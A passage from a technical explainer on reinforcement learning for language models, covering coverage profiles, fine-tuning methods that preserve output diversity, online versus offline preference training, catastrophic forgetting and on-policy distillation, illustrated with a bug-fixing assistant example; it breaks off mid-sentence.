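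This may be why training length has such different effects. In the factory puzzles, the breakthrough came about 450 steps into the second stage, so a researcher who stopped at 400 would have reported that reinforcement learning had failed. On problems that a model already solves fairly often, further steps mostly reinforce the solutions that are already common.

Partial credit can also stall learning. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the share of tests passed, the model learned to pass some tests and then stopped improving, with almost no complete solutions. The bug-fixing assistant could fail in the same way. The hotel's surcharge patch corrects one customer's bill, so partial credit would reinforce the patch, and the company would later have to train the assistant out of using it by rewarding only repairs that pass every test.

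## Why reinforcement learning depends on the coverage it starts from

Training can't reinforce a success that the policy never samples. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and let E be the expected number of attempts needed to get the first success. The policy always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

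| Success rate per attempt | Expected attempts to first success | Groups of eight with any success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

The last column matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Another algorithm could penalise the failures, but this would raise the probability of all other responses, nearly all of which are also wrong. With a success rate of one in a million and 768 attempts per step, as in the factory-puzzle experiment, the first success would take about 1,300 steps on average.

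The success rate can rise before the first success if the model learns from partial credit or easier problems, as happened with those puzzles. But Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TailSFT* that until such transfer begins, the amount of training signal depends on the starting model's success rate.

### The coverage profile

A success rate describes one problem and one test, and the developer of a base model doesn't know every task that people will later want it to do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore compare the model with the data it learned from. If q is the data distribution and π is the model, their *coverage profile* is

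$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the probability that a response drawn from the data is at least N times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. A lower value is better, despite the name, because it measures the share of the data that the model underweights by a factor of N or more.

Suppose an imperfect clone has learned from the logs with five bug-fixing strategies, and treat each strategy as one response.

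| Strategy | Share of logs | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the line in the error message | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Copy the fix for a similar bug | 30% | 38% | 0.8 |
| Write a failing test, then repair | 15% | 1% | 15 |
| Rerun the program unchanged | 10% | 10.99% | 0.9 |
| Find the change that caused the bug | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |

The coverage profile is 20 per cent at N = 10 because the model underweights two strategies by a factor of at least 10. It falls to 5 per cent at N = 100 and to zero at N = 1,000.

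The profile is closely tied to *best-of-N*, which means drawing N responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. With a pass-or-fail score, best-of-N succeeds whenever at least one response passes, so its success rate is pass@N. If the model underweights a response by a factor of less than N, drawing roughly N times as many responses compensates. Best-of-N will usually not draw responses that the model underweights by much more than that.

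Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_N is at most a half, 2N log(1/ε) attempts are enough to come within Cov_N + ε of the data's success rate. For the model in the table, with N = 100 and ε = 0.05, about 600 attempts are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the logs' success rate. There is also a converse for the worst case, where the only correct responses are those the model underweights.

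The connection with reinforcement learning is looser. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-N performance predicted well how a model did after reinforcement learning, but they say the minimum coverage reinforcement learning needs is unknown. In the factory puzzles, for example, partial credit let training succeed with almost no initial coverage of complete solutions.

### What the training loss says about coverage

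Training on logged responses lowers the KL divergence from the data to the model, and this divergence limits how bad coverage can be. For N greater than e,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

To see why, let c be Cov_N. The badly covered responses have a log ratio of at least log N, so they add at least c log N to the divergence. The other responses make up 1 − c of the data, and the model gives them a total probability of at most 1, so they lower the divergence by at most −(1 − c) log(1 − c), which is at most c. The divergence is therefore at least c log N − c, and rearranging gives the bound.

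For a divergence of 5, the bound is about 0.85 at N = 1,000 and 0.39 at N = 1,000,000. Even at the larger N, the bound allows the model to badly underweight about 39 per cent of its data. Lowering the bound to 10 per cent would require an N of about 10²².

A model with a divergence of 5 may still be good, because the divergence is summed over the whole response. In a response of 500 tokens, it averages only 0.01 per token. At the same rate, a response of 5,000 tokens has a divergence of 50, and the bound is not useful for any feasible number of attempts.

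Chen and colleagues argue that coverage is usually much better than this, because it improves faster during training than cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, and the model only has to learn how common that kind is. A set of 1,000 logged responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that kind. The best fit to such a set gives the unusual kind a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.1 per cent, because the model misses just that share of the data.

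The general argument relies on the logarithmic loss. When a model underweights a logged response by a factor of N relative to the true data distribution, its log-likelihood on that response is lower by log N. A model that did this to many logged responses would fit the logs worse than the true distribution does, so training to the best fit would not select it. The resulting bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on response length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. By contrast, in a simple family of models constructed for comparison, the divergence after n examples can be as large as H/(4n), where H is the response length.

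The result assumes that some available model matches the data distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit. Real training takes a series of small steps instead. Chen and colleagues show that, for simple linear models and a single pass through the data, ordinary gradient steps can give coverage that worsens in proportion to length. Normalising the step size removes the dependence on length.

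They tested the idea on a graph-reasoning task, where they could calculate both the divergence and coverage. The divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while coverage stayed about the same. In another run, the divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well when N was small, and coverage predicted it better when N was large. The version of the model with the lowest loss was therefore not always the best one for repeated sampling.

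Outside such experiments, developers usually can't calculate the coverage profile because they don't know the true probability of each response in the data. They can instead run a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each version, they count the logged responses to which a rival version gives at least N times as much probability. They repeat this for every rival, note the version's highest count, and choose the version whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method chose versions with better pass@N than choosing by lowest divergence did.

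All of this concerns how well the model covers the data, which helps only if the data contain good responses. Chen and colleagues assume that they do, and the assumption matters a great deal when good responses are rare. If a tenth of the data is correct and the model fails to cover 1 per cent of the data, that 1 per cent might consist entirely of correct responses, and the model would then miss a tenth of them. If only one response in 1,000 is correct, failing to cover 0.1 per cent of the data could mean missing every correct response.

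### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2016, already showed the value of a broad starting policy. Its developers trained one network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved a copy by reinforcement learning through self-play. The second network usually beat the first. But AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used a network to pick out continuations worth examining, and the search worked better with the imitation network.

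The developers thought the likely reason was that humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning favours the single best one. A search can examine and reject a few weak suggestions with little computation, but it may never examine a good move to which its network gives a very low probability.

### How supervised fine-tuning loses coverage

Language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and this stage can reduce the coverage that the base model had. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found that variety fell after fine-tuning across several families of models. Some of these models had only been pretrained, so earlier alignment training cannot explain their loss of variety.

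They attribute the loss to two causes. A model trained on a small dataset learns the dominant patterns in the data and neglects the rare ones, and the same training can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining.

Malladi and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small experiment. They first trained a model to find routes through graphs, each with eight equally common valid routes, then fine-tuned it on examples that rewarded one route per graph. Most examples followed one rule for choosing the route, and a minority followed another. Standard fine-tuning gave the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but the model concentrated on routes that followed the majority rule. Three methods that stopped training on well-learned examples all had much better pass@8.

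One remedy is to change the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko propose a version called TOFU, which has two parts. The first applies the loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. For example, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 90 per cent and another token 10 per cent, squaring and rescaling gives 98.8 and 1.2 per cent. The loss is then already close to its minimum, so training does little to remove the remaining 10 per cent from the model itself. The second part gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly. With the method's exponent set to 2, a correct token with a probability of 10 per cent gets about 42 times the weight of one with 90 per cent. They report more varied output without a serious loss of quality.

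### Better coverage before reinforcement learning

TailSFT, Malladi and colleagues' method, keeps the loss function unchanged but changes which examples contribute to it. Before fine-tuning, the developer records the model's loss on every demonstration. In each batch, the developer then skips the demonstrations whose loss has fallen furthest from its recorded value and trains the model on the rest. Making an already likely response more likely would reduce the average loss, but it would not improve coverage and could take probability from other good responses.

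They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on four datasets and compared TailSFT with standard fine-tuning in 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. Pass@16 improved in 15 of them, by nearly 17 percentage points in one case, while pass@1 rose in nine and fell in nine. TailSFT helped most reliably where standard fine-tuning had lost more coverage than it gained. A developer can estimate this net loss from the base model and one standard fine-tuning run.

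They then continued training some of these models with GRPO. The table gives TailSFT's lead over standard fine-tuning, in percentage points, on a set of short programming problems called MBPP+.

| Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | −1.68 | +4.14 | +3.93 |
| Magicoder | −0.75 | +3.35 | +2.72 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | −2.44 | +1.15 | +1.62 |

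In all three cases, the model that was worse on a single attempt before reinforcement learning was better afterwards. The later gain was also larger when the earlier lead in pass@16 was larger. Three comparisons can't establish a general rule, but they are the most direct evidence here that coverage matters for reinforcement learning itself, because both models in each comparison went through the same GRPO procedure. TailSFT also did better after GRPO in two comparisons on maths problems, by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

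A developer can also try to restore variety that a model has already lost. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) ask a model for five solutions to a problem, one at a time, each time showing it all its earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then fine-tune the model to produce each solution when prompted with only the problem. The method, DRY-SFT, uses no reward and doesn't check whether the solutions are correct.

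The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of programming problems.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@100 before | Pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% |

The new model does slightly worse on its first attempt on two benchmarks and substantially worse on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. The method therefore makes the model worse for a user who needs a single answer, but a user who can check answers does better with the new model by the second or third attempt.

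As a control, Fithian and colleagues also trained the model on solutions it had written independently, which changed pass@100 by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. A small effect is expected, because updates on a model's own unscored samples cancel out on average. By contrast, showing the model its earlier solutions changes what it writes, and fine-tuning makes that change part of its normal behaviour. Pass@100 also rose on problems held out of training, so memorised answers don't explain the gain.

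DRY-SFT solved 244 problems that the original model had failed in all 200 attempts, and failed 37 that the original had solved. Some of these changes will be luck, but the split is far too uneven for luck alone to explain. Across nine models, the method tended to help more when a model's solutions were less varied, and some models whose solutions were already varied lost coverage.

Fithian and colleagues suggest following DRY-SFT with reinforcement learning, but they did not test this. The TailSFT results make it reasonable to try. A similar benefit isn't certain, though, because DRY-SFT adds different responses from TailSFT and some of its training examples are wrong.

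### Encouraging variety during reinforcement learning

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reinforcement learning stage itself, with one measure for problems the model already solves and another for those it doesn't.

The first is a bonus for correct responses that differ from earlier correct responses to the same problem. A small separate model turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the bonus depends on how far that list is from the nearest one for an earlier correct response. Wrong responses get no bonus. When every attempt in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the bonus still favours the less familiar solutions, which makes one good patch less likely to crowd out another.

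The second measure is for problems on which every attempt fails. Training picks a promising opening from the failed attempts and later has the model continue from there. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates from all possible openings, so unless all openings are equally good, some are better than average. Suppose a tenth of openings lead to success once in 100 attempts and the rest never do. Starting from scratch then takes 1,000 attempts on average to succeed, while starting from a good opening takes 100. But this can't help if no opening the model writes ever leads to a correct answer.

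It is hard to recognise a good opening without knowing the answer. Hu and colleagues choose the opening that the model wrote with the least uncertainty about each next token. In a test on 600 openings, this uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.23 with later success, which makes it a weak guide, though better than the 20 alternatives they tried. They tested only problems that the model had solved at least once, so it is uncertain how well the method works on problems the model has never solved, where it matters most.

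For Qwen3-1.7B, the full method raised average pass@1 on six maths benchmarks from 47.1 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 52.0, and pass@16 from 66.4 to 73.2. The gains for Nemotron-1.5B were only 1.0 and 2.6 points.

Most of the benefit came from the bonus. On its own it raised the first model's pass@1 by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2, while restarting from partial solutions raised pass@1 by 0.9 and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Restarting probably narrows the search when nothing keeps the openings varied. But making the bonus five times larger left the model worse than ordinary GRPO on both measures.

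The main drawback is the extra training time. The full method added about 328 seconds to each training step, or nearly 23 hours over the 250 steps of the main experiment. Comparing word sequences instead of meanings halves the extra time, but the gain in pass@16 is five points smaller.

### Coverage in preference data

Coverage also matters when no program can check the answer and developers train on human preferences instead. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that fitting a policy directly to pairs of responses in which the preferred one is marked needs much broader data coverage than fitting a reward model to those pairs and training the policy online against it.

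Their main example of an offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a preferred response y⁺, a rejected response y⁻ and a starting policy π₀, its loss depends only on the difference

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}$$

Suppose the bug-fixing assistant starts by writing each of the two good booking patches half the time, and every comparison in the dataset is between those two. If training lowers both probabilities from 50 to 45 per cent, the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does the loss. The other 10 per cent could go to a response that deletes the booking. No comparison includes that response, so the loss can't penalise it.

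Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would discourage the assistant from deleting bookings, because the penalty applies to responses that the current policy samples. Once the assistant starts deleting bookings, it receives a large penalty because the starting policy almost never did so. Song and colleagues also give a limit on how far the policy can move. If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R in reward over the starting policy, so the optimal policy's penalty is at most 2R. With a penalty of strength b, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is therefore at most 2R/b.

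As a result, online training needs good data coverage only for policies within that distance of the starting policy. DPO's guarantee needs it for every policy, including one that always gives the starting policy's least likely response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. The starting policy must give at least one of them a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷, and DPO's error bound grows in proportion to the inverse of that probability.

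This doesn't contradict the proof by Swamy and colleagues that the offline and online routes can end at the same policy. That proof assumes ideal conditions, whereas here the learned reward is accurate only on average over the responses that the data cover. But the online guarantee fails if the reward model can give an unfamiliar response an unlimited score. Developers usually prevent this by clipping or rescaling rewards.

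Song and colleagues used the analysis to design a compromise called HyPO, which trains on the offline pairs as DPO does but also applies the KL penalty using samples from the current policy, which don't need to be scored. They tested it on summarising online posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 as the judge. HyPO's summaries won 50.5 per cent of comparisons, against 44.4 per cent for DPO's, and its divergence from the starting policy was 49, against 69 for DPO. Its win rate was below published results for full online reinforcement learning, so better control of the divergence probably explains only part of the online advantage.

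## What comes from on-policy data and what comes from reward

Online reinforcement learning differs from behaviour cloning in both its data and its training signal. HyPO, which applies a KL penalty to the policy's own unscored samples, gets part of the benefit of online training without any new reward. Other experiments separate data from training signal more fully: some keep the reward and change where the data come from, while others keep the data on-policy and replace the reward with imitation.

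### Forgetting while learning a new task

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at older ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under each kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions or software tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

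The balance between learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With fine-tuning, the old scores fell, most sharply for maths, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop. The maths demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1 and the chemistry ones from GPT-4o, so the fine-tuned models had to learn another model's way of writing along with the task.

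Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated robot arm. They started from OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, and taught it to pick up a can from 100 starting positions. For fine-tuning, another robot policy supplied ten successful demonstrations per position. For reinforcement learning, the arm made five attempts per position in each round and received a reward for success. When the two methods had similar success rates with the can, the arm trained on its own attempts remained better at opening and closing drawers than the one trained on demonstrations.

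The robot experiment changes the data and the training signal together, so it doesn't show what each one added. A version in which the demonstrating policy corrected the arm's own attempts, as in DAgger, would have kept the data on-policy without using reward.

### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what determines forgetting in a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to answer any handwritten digit with a digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, any of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 was correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone. In one version of supervised fine-tuning, every even digit was labelled 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning instead rewarded any answer of the right parity. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

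They measured the KL divergence from the base model to the trained model on the new task. In the small network, the runs from both methods lay close to a single curve relating forgetting to this divergence, and the curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58 per cent. In their language models, the divergence accounted for 71 per cent. A developer can therefore estimate the risk of forgetting from the new task alone, without listing every ability that might suffer.

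If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, fine-tuning should cause little forgetting when its labels are close to the base model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to those answers, and fine-tuning on them caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning. Both results support the ingredients view, since the training method mattered less than the answers the model learned to give.

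Reinforcement learning might stay close to the base model because it trains on the model's own attempts, or because it learns from failures as well as successes. Four methods cover the combinations of these two properties.

| | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy data** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| **Offline data** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce has the model attempt a problem, uses the reward only to select the correct attempts, and trains the model to imitate them. SimPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, which in this case were written by other models. On the chemistry questions, 1–0 Reinforce and the other on-policy method forgot little, while SimPO and the other offline method forgot more. Learning from incorrect answers therefore doesn't explain the difference, since SimPO does this and 1–0 Reinforce doesn't.

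### Why a model's own successes keep it close

Let p be the starting policy and S the set of successful responses. For any policy q that always succeeds, a short calculation gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every policy q that always succeeds, and the other term is zero only if q equals p restricted to its successes. The closest such policy to p therefore drops p's failures and keeps its successes in their original proportions.

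In the booking example, the clone changes the comparison in 60 per cent of its attempts, moves the end date in 30 per cent and adds the surcharge in 10 per cent. The successful policy closest to the clone never adds the surcharge and uses the other two patches in a ratio of 2 to 1. Its divergence from the clone is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Copying a programmer who always moves the end date would also give perfect results, but the divergence would be −log 0.3, or about 1.2.

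Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training reaches the successful policy closest to the starting policy, among those the model can represent, under conditions that real training meets only roughly. In particular, each round must fit the policy to its own successes almost exactly, and the errors over all rounds must have a finite total. Small gradient steps can violate these requirements. In the booking example, the ratio between the two good patches drifts from 2:1 to about 10:1 under exact gradient training, as calculated earlier. But a policy with that ratio and no surcharge is still only 0.27 away from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning can therefore miss the closest solution and still stay much closer to the starting policy than a clone of somebody else would.

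The proof also uses the divergence weighted by the trained policy, but the divergence weighted by the base model predicted forgetting best. This mattered little in the small network, where the divergence used in the proof accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

### The same reward with fresher data

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing* and tested the alternatives more directly. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then measured the average change in accuracy across the other two tasks, a maths test and two safety tests. The fine-tuning data were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

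Each cell gives the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on the others, in percentage points.

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +7.5 / +0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuning | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
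| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +11.9 / +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

Removing GRPO's usual KL penalty barely changed Chen and colleagues' results, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty doesn't seem to explain most of the difference in forgetting. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare each attempt with the group average. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO, so its low forgetting is often hard to interpret. The fairest comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where REINFORCE and fine-tuning improved performance on the trained task by similar amounts, but only fine-tuning damaged the other abilities.

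Another method, Self-SFT, isolates the effect of the data's age. The initial model writes five responses to each prompt, the developer keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on them for two epochs (passes through the dataset). Self-SFT uses the same pass-or-fail check as GRPO and the model's own style of writing, but it still caused a lot of forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO.

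Chen and colleagues then had the current model write a new set of responses at the start of each epoch. In tests on two Qwen models with IFEval and MMLU, this method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on the trained task, with little or no forgetting. A developer can therefore save computing time by generating new samples less often than every step and still get much of the benefit. Fine-tuning on attempts saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

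Training a model on its own old samples can harm it, even when they teach no new task. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 essay by Kevin Lu for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on responses that it had written itself. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Lu proposes that the updates cancel out on average at the start, but any one batch still changes the model slightly. The remaining samples then come from an earlier version of the model, so they are no longer on-policy. This explanation fits the poor results of Self-SFT.

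Chen and colleagues are less sure that KL divergence from the base model accounts for forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, and sometimes the method with the higher divergence caused less forgetting. After training on MMLU, the smaller Qwen model's divergence was 3.0 under Self-SFT and 9.2 under ordinary fine-tuning, but it lost more of its other abilities under Self-SFT (14.0 points against 11.9). Their estimates used only 100 examples each, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Divergence is a useful warning sign, but the two studies together don't establish that it causes forgetting.

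### Losing variety without losing other abilities

These results are compatible with the evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less varied, because a model can give a narrower range of answers to one prompt without forgetting how to do other tasks. The bug-fixing assistant, for example, might end up repairing every booking loop by changing the comparison and still write a customer email as well as it did before.

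A model can also lose variety while moving fairly little from the base model. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely ways to write a correct answer, and training puts 99 per cent of the probability on one of them. This is a severe collapse, but the KL divergence from the base model is only about 4.6. If a model instead learns to copy somebody else's 500-token solutions, with an average divergence of 0.1 per token, the total is 50. Chen and colleagues measured a divergence of 2.6 for GRPO and 61.1 for fine-tuning on a larger model's responses, using the smallest Llama model on IFEval.

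Chen and colleagues simulated when each method causes forgetting, using one bell-shaped curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the policy could form only one peak, it had to move away from the old curve to reach the new one, and the reinforcement-like objective lost slightly more of the overlap with the old curve than the imitation-like objective did (0.70 against 0.64). If the policy already had a spare second peak, the reinforcement-like objective moved that peak and left the other almost unchanged, while the imitation-like objective lost 0.12. When the new task was far enough from the spare peak, the reinforcement-like objective also began to cause forgetting.

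A large language model has many peaks in this sense, so the second case is probably the better guide. That case also suggests that either method may cause forgetting when a task is very unlike anything the model already does.

Both studies of forgetting measured accuracy but did not test how many problems the model could solve in hundreds of attempts. A model could keep its usual score on an old task while losing rare solutions to it. Reinforcement learning also does not always reduce variety more than fine-tuning. In the comparison of search agents trained on the same questions, fine-tuning reduced it more.

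### A teacher that marks every token

On-policy distillation trains a model on its own attempts, but without a task reward. A smaller model, the student, generates a response. A stronger model, the teacher, computes the probability it would have given each token at the same point in the response. The student is then updated to be more likely to choose tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to choose the others. The updated student generates new responses, and the process repeats.

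The score for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. In the table, each booking patch counts as a single token.

| Patch | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the comparison | 60% | 80% | +0.29 |
| Move the end date | 30% | 19% | −0.46 |
| Add a surcharge | 10% | 1% | −2.30 |

The score averages about −0.20 over the student's outputs, which is minus the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. Nobody runs the patches, so if the teacher gave high probability to the surcharge, the student would learn to add it.

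The teacher's signal is much more detailed than a pass-or-fail reward. Lu gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which a student model treated as plain arithmetic and got wrong. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens where the reasoning began to go wrong. It didn't penalise the final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier mistakes. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every token equally.

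Qwen's developers reported that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800. In a similar experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, Lu used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 steps, after ordinary distillation on 400,000 prompts. Lu estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than continuing ordinary distillation, but the estimate relies on extrapolating ordinary distillation to 2 million prompts. The compute figures from both experiments exclude training the teacher.

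Another of Lu's experiments gives a better idea of what reward contributes. He trained a base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach its final level, and the copy reached it in fewer than 10. Most of the training steps in reinforcement learning apparently went into finding a good way to solve the problems. Once one model has found it, another can quickly learn to imitate that model by training on its own attempts, with no further reward.

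On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model loses during fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B followed 85 per cent of instructions correctly on IFEval but could answer only 18 per cent of questions about Thinking Machines Lab's internal documents. Fine-tuning on a mixture of documents and chat raised the document score to 36 per cent but lowered instruction following to 79 per cent. Lu then trained the fine-tuned model with the original Qwen3-8B as its teacher, using chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Instruction following recovered to 83 per cent, and the document score rose to 41 per cent. The student had to learn the facts in the documents through fine-tuning, because it can't discover facts about a company by trial and error if it never writes them.

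### When closer imitation makes the student worse

Lu calls the teacher's score "unhackable", on the grounds that a low divergence always means behaviour that the teacher would consider likely. Later tests show that such a score doesn't guarantee better answers. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, trained small Qwen3 models with teachers of different sizes and tested them on six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 32.7 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter teacher but only 29.3 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. None of the three students did best with the largest teacher.

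*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that the student wasn't exposed to in training. A teacher with a higher test score doesn't necessarily meet either condition.

Acikgoz and colleagues also tested using reward first. They trained the 4-billion-parameter student with reinforcement learning until it scored 38.5 per cent, 3.6 points below a 14-billion-parameter teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation from that teacher. The student's divergence from the teacher fell steadily, but its accuracy also fell, to 28.4 per cent. The data remained on-policy throughout, so the loss of 10 points came from changing the signal. The student may have given up a way of reasoning that suited it and copied much of the teacher's style without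 being able to carry out the teacher's solutions.

Briefly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's correct solutions prepared it better for distillation. This fine-tuning raised the student's peak score from 33.6 to 35.4 per cent and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. The benefit stopped growing after about 75 to 150 steps.

Reward helped much more when Acikgoz and colleagues applied it to the teacher. A teacher improved by reinforcement learning produced much better students than one trained to imitate its own correct solutions to the same problems. Using both the improved teacher and the fine-tuned student gave a final accuracy of 43.8 per cent, compared with 29.2 for distillation alone. This exceeded the original teacher's score of about 42, but the preparation took extra training.

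They also found that, among students of similar accuracy, those prepared by on-policy distillation did better after reinforcement learning than those prepared by fine-tuning, and the lead grew with more training. Differences in the overall randomness of the students' output didn't explain this lead. As with TailSFT, the score before reinforcement learning was, on its own, a poor guide to what reinforcement learning could achieve.

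### Why a checker can be easier to learn

In training on human preferences, an online method's reward model learns from the same fixed set of comparisons as an offline method. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods reach the same policy under ideal conditions, so any advantage of the online method needs a separate explanation.

They first checked that online training had a real advantage. They trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, to summarise online posts. The offline version applied DPO to human comparisons. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same model and used the same settings and number of steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher,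 and this lead stayed about the same as they varied the amount of human data.

Several familiar explanations can't account for all of these results. Both versions used the same penalty for moving away from their starting policy, so better control of that distance isn't enough to explain them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, although it should have helped if extra samples merely made optimisation easier. An online round still improved the offline policy when every comparison came from a single model's summaries, so the improvement didn't require a more varied dataset for the reward model.

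Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a checker is often simpler than a generator. In a maze, for example, confirming that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than choosing the right turn at every junction. If training tends to find simple functions first, it can learn the checker from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that satisfies the checker, which rules out most of the policies that an offline method would have to consider.

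The counting argument for cloning, in which the data needed grew with log(20M) for M candidate policies, gives a rough estimate of the reduction in data. If 50 situations each have two possible actions, there are 2^50 candidates and log(20M) is about 38. If only 1,000 of those policies are the best response to some simple checker, log(20M) is about 10, so the learner needs roughly a quarter of the data.

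Two measurements support the idea for summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the policy. A reward model with no constraint on how it scored a whole summary also predicted unseen preferences better than one whose score had to be the sum of a policy's token log-probabilities, even though both started from the same network and used the same comparisons.

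The explanation also implies that the online advantage should vanish when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways:

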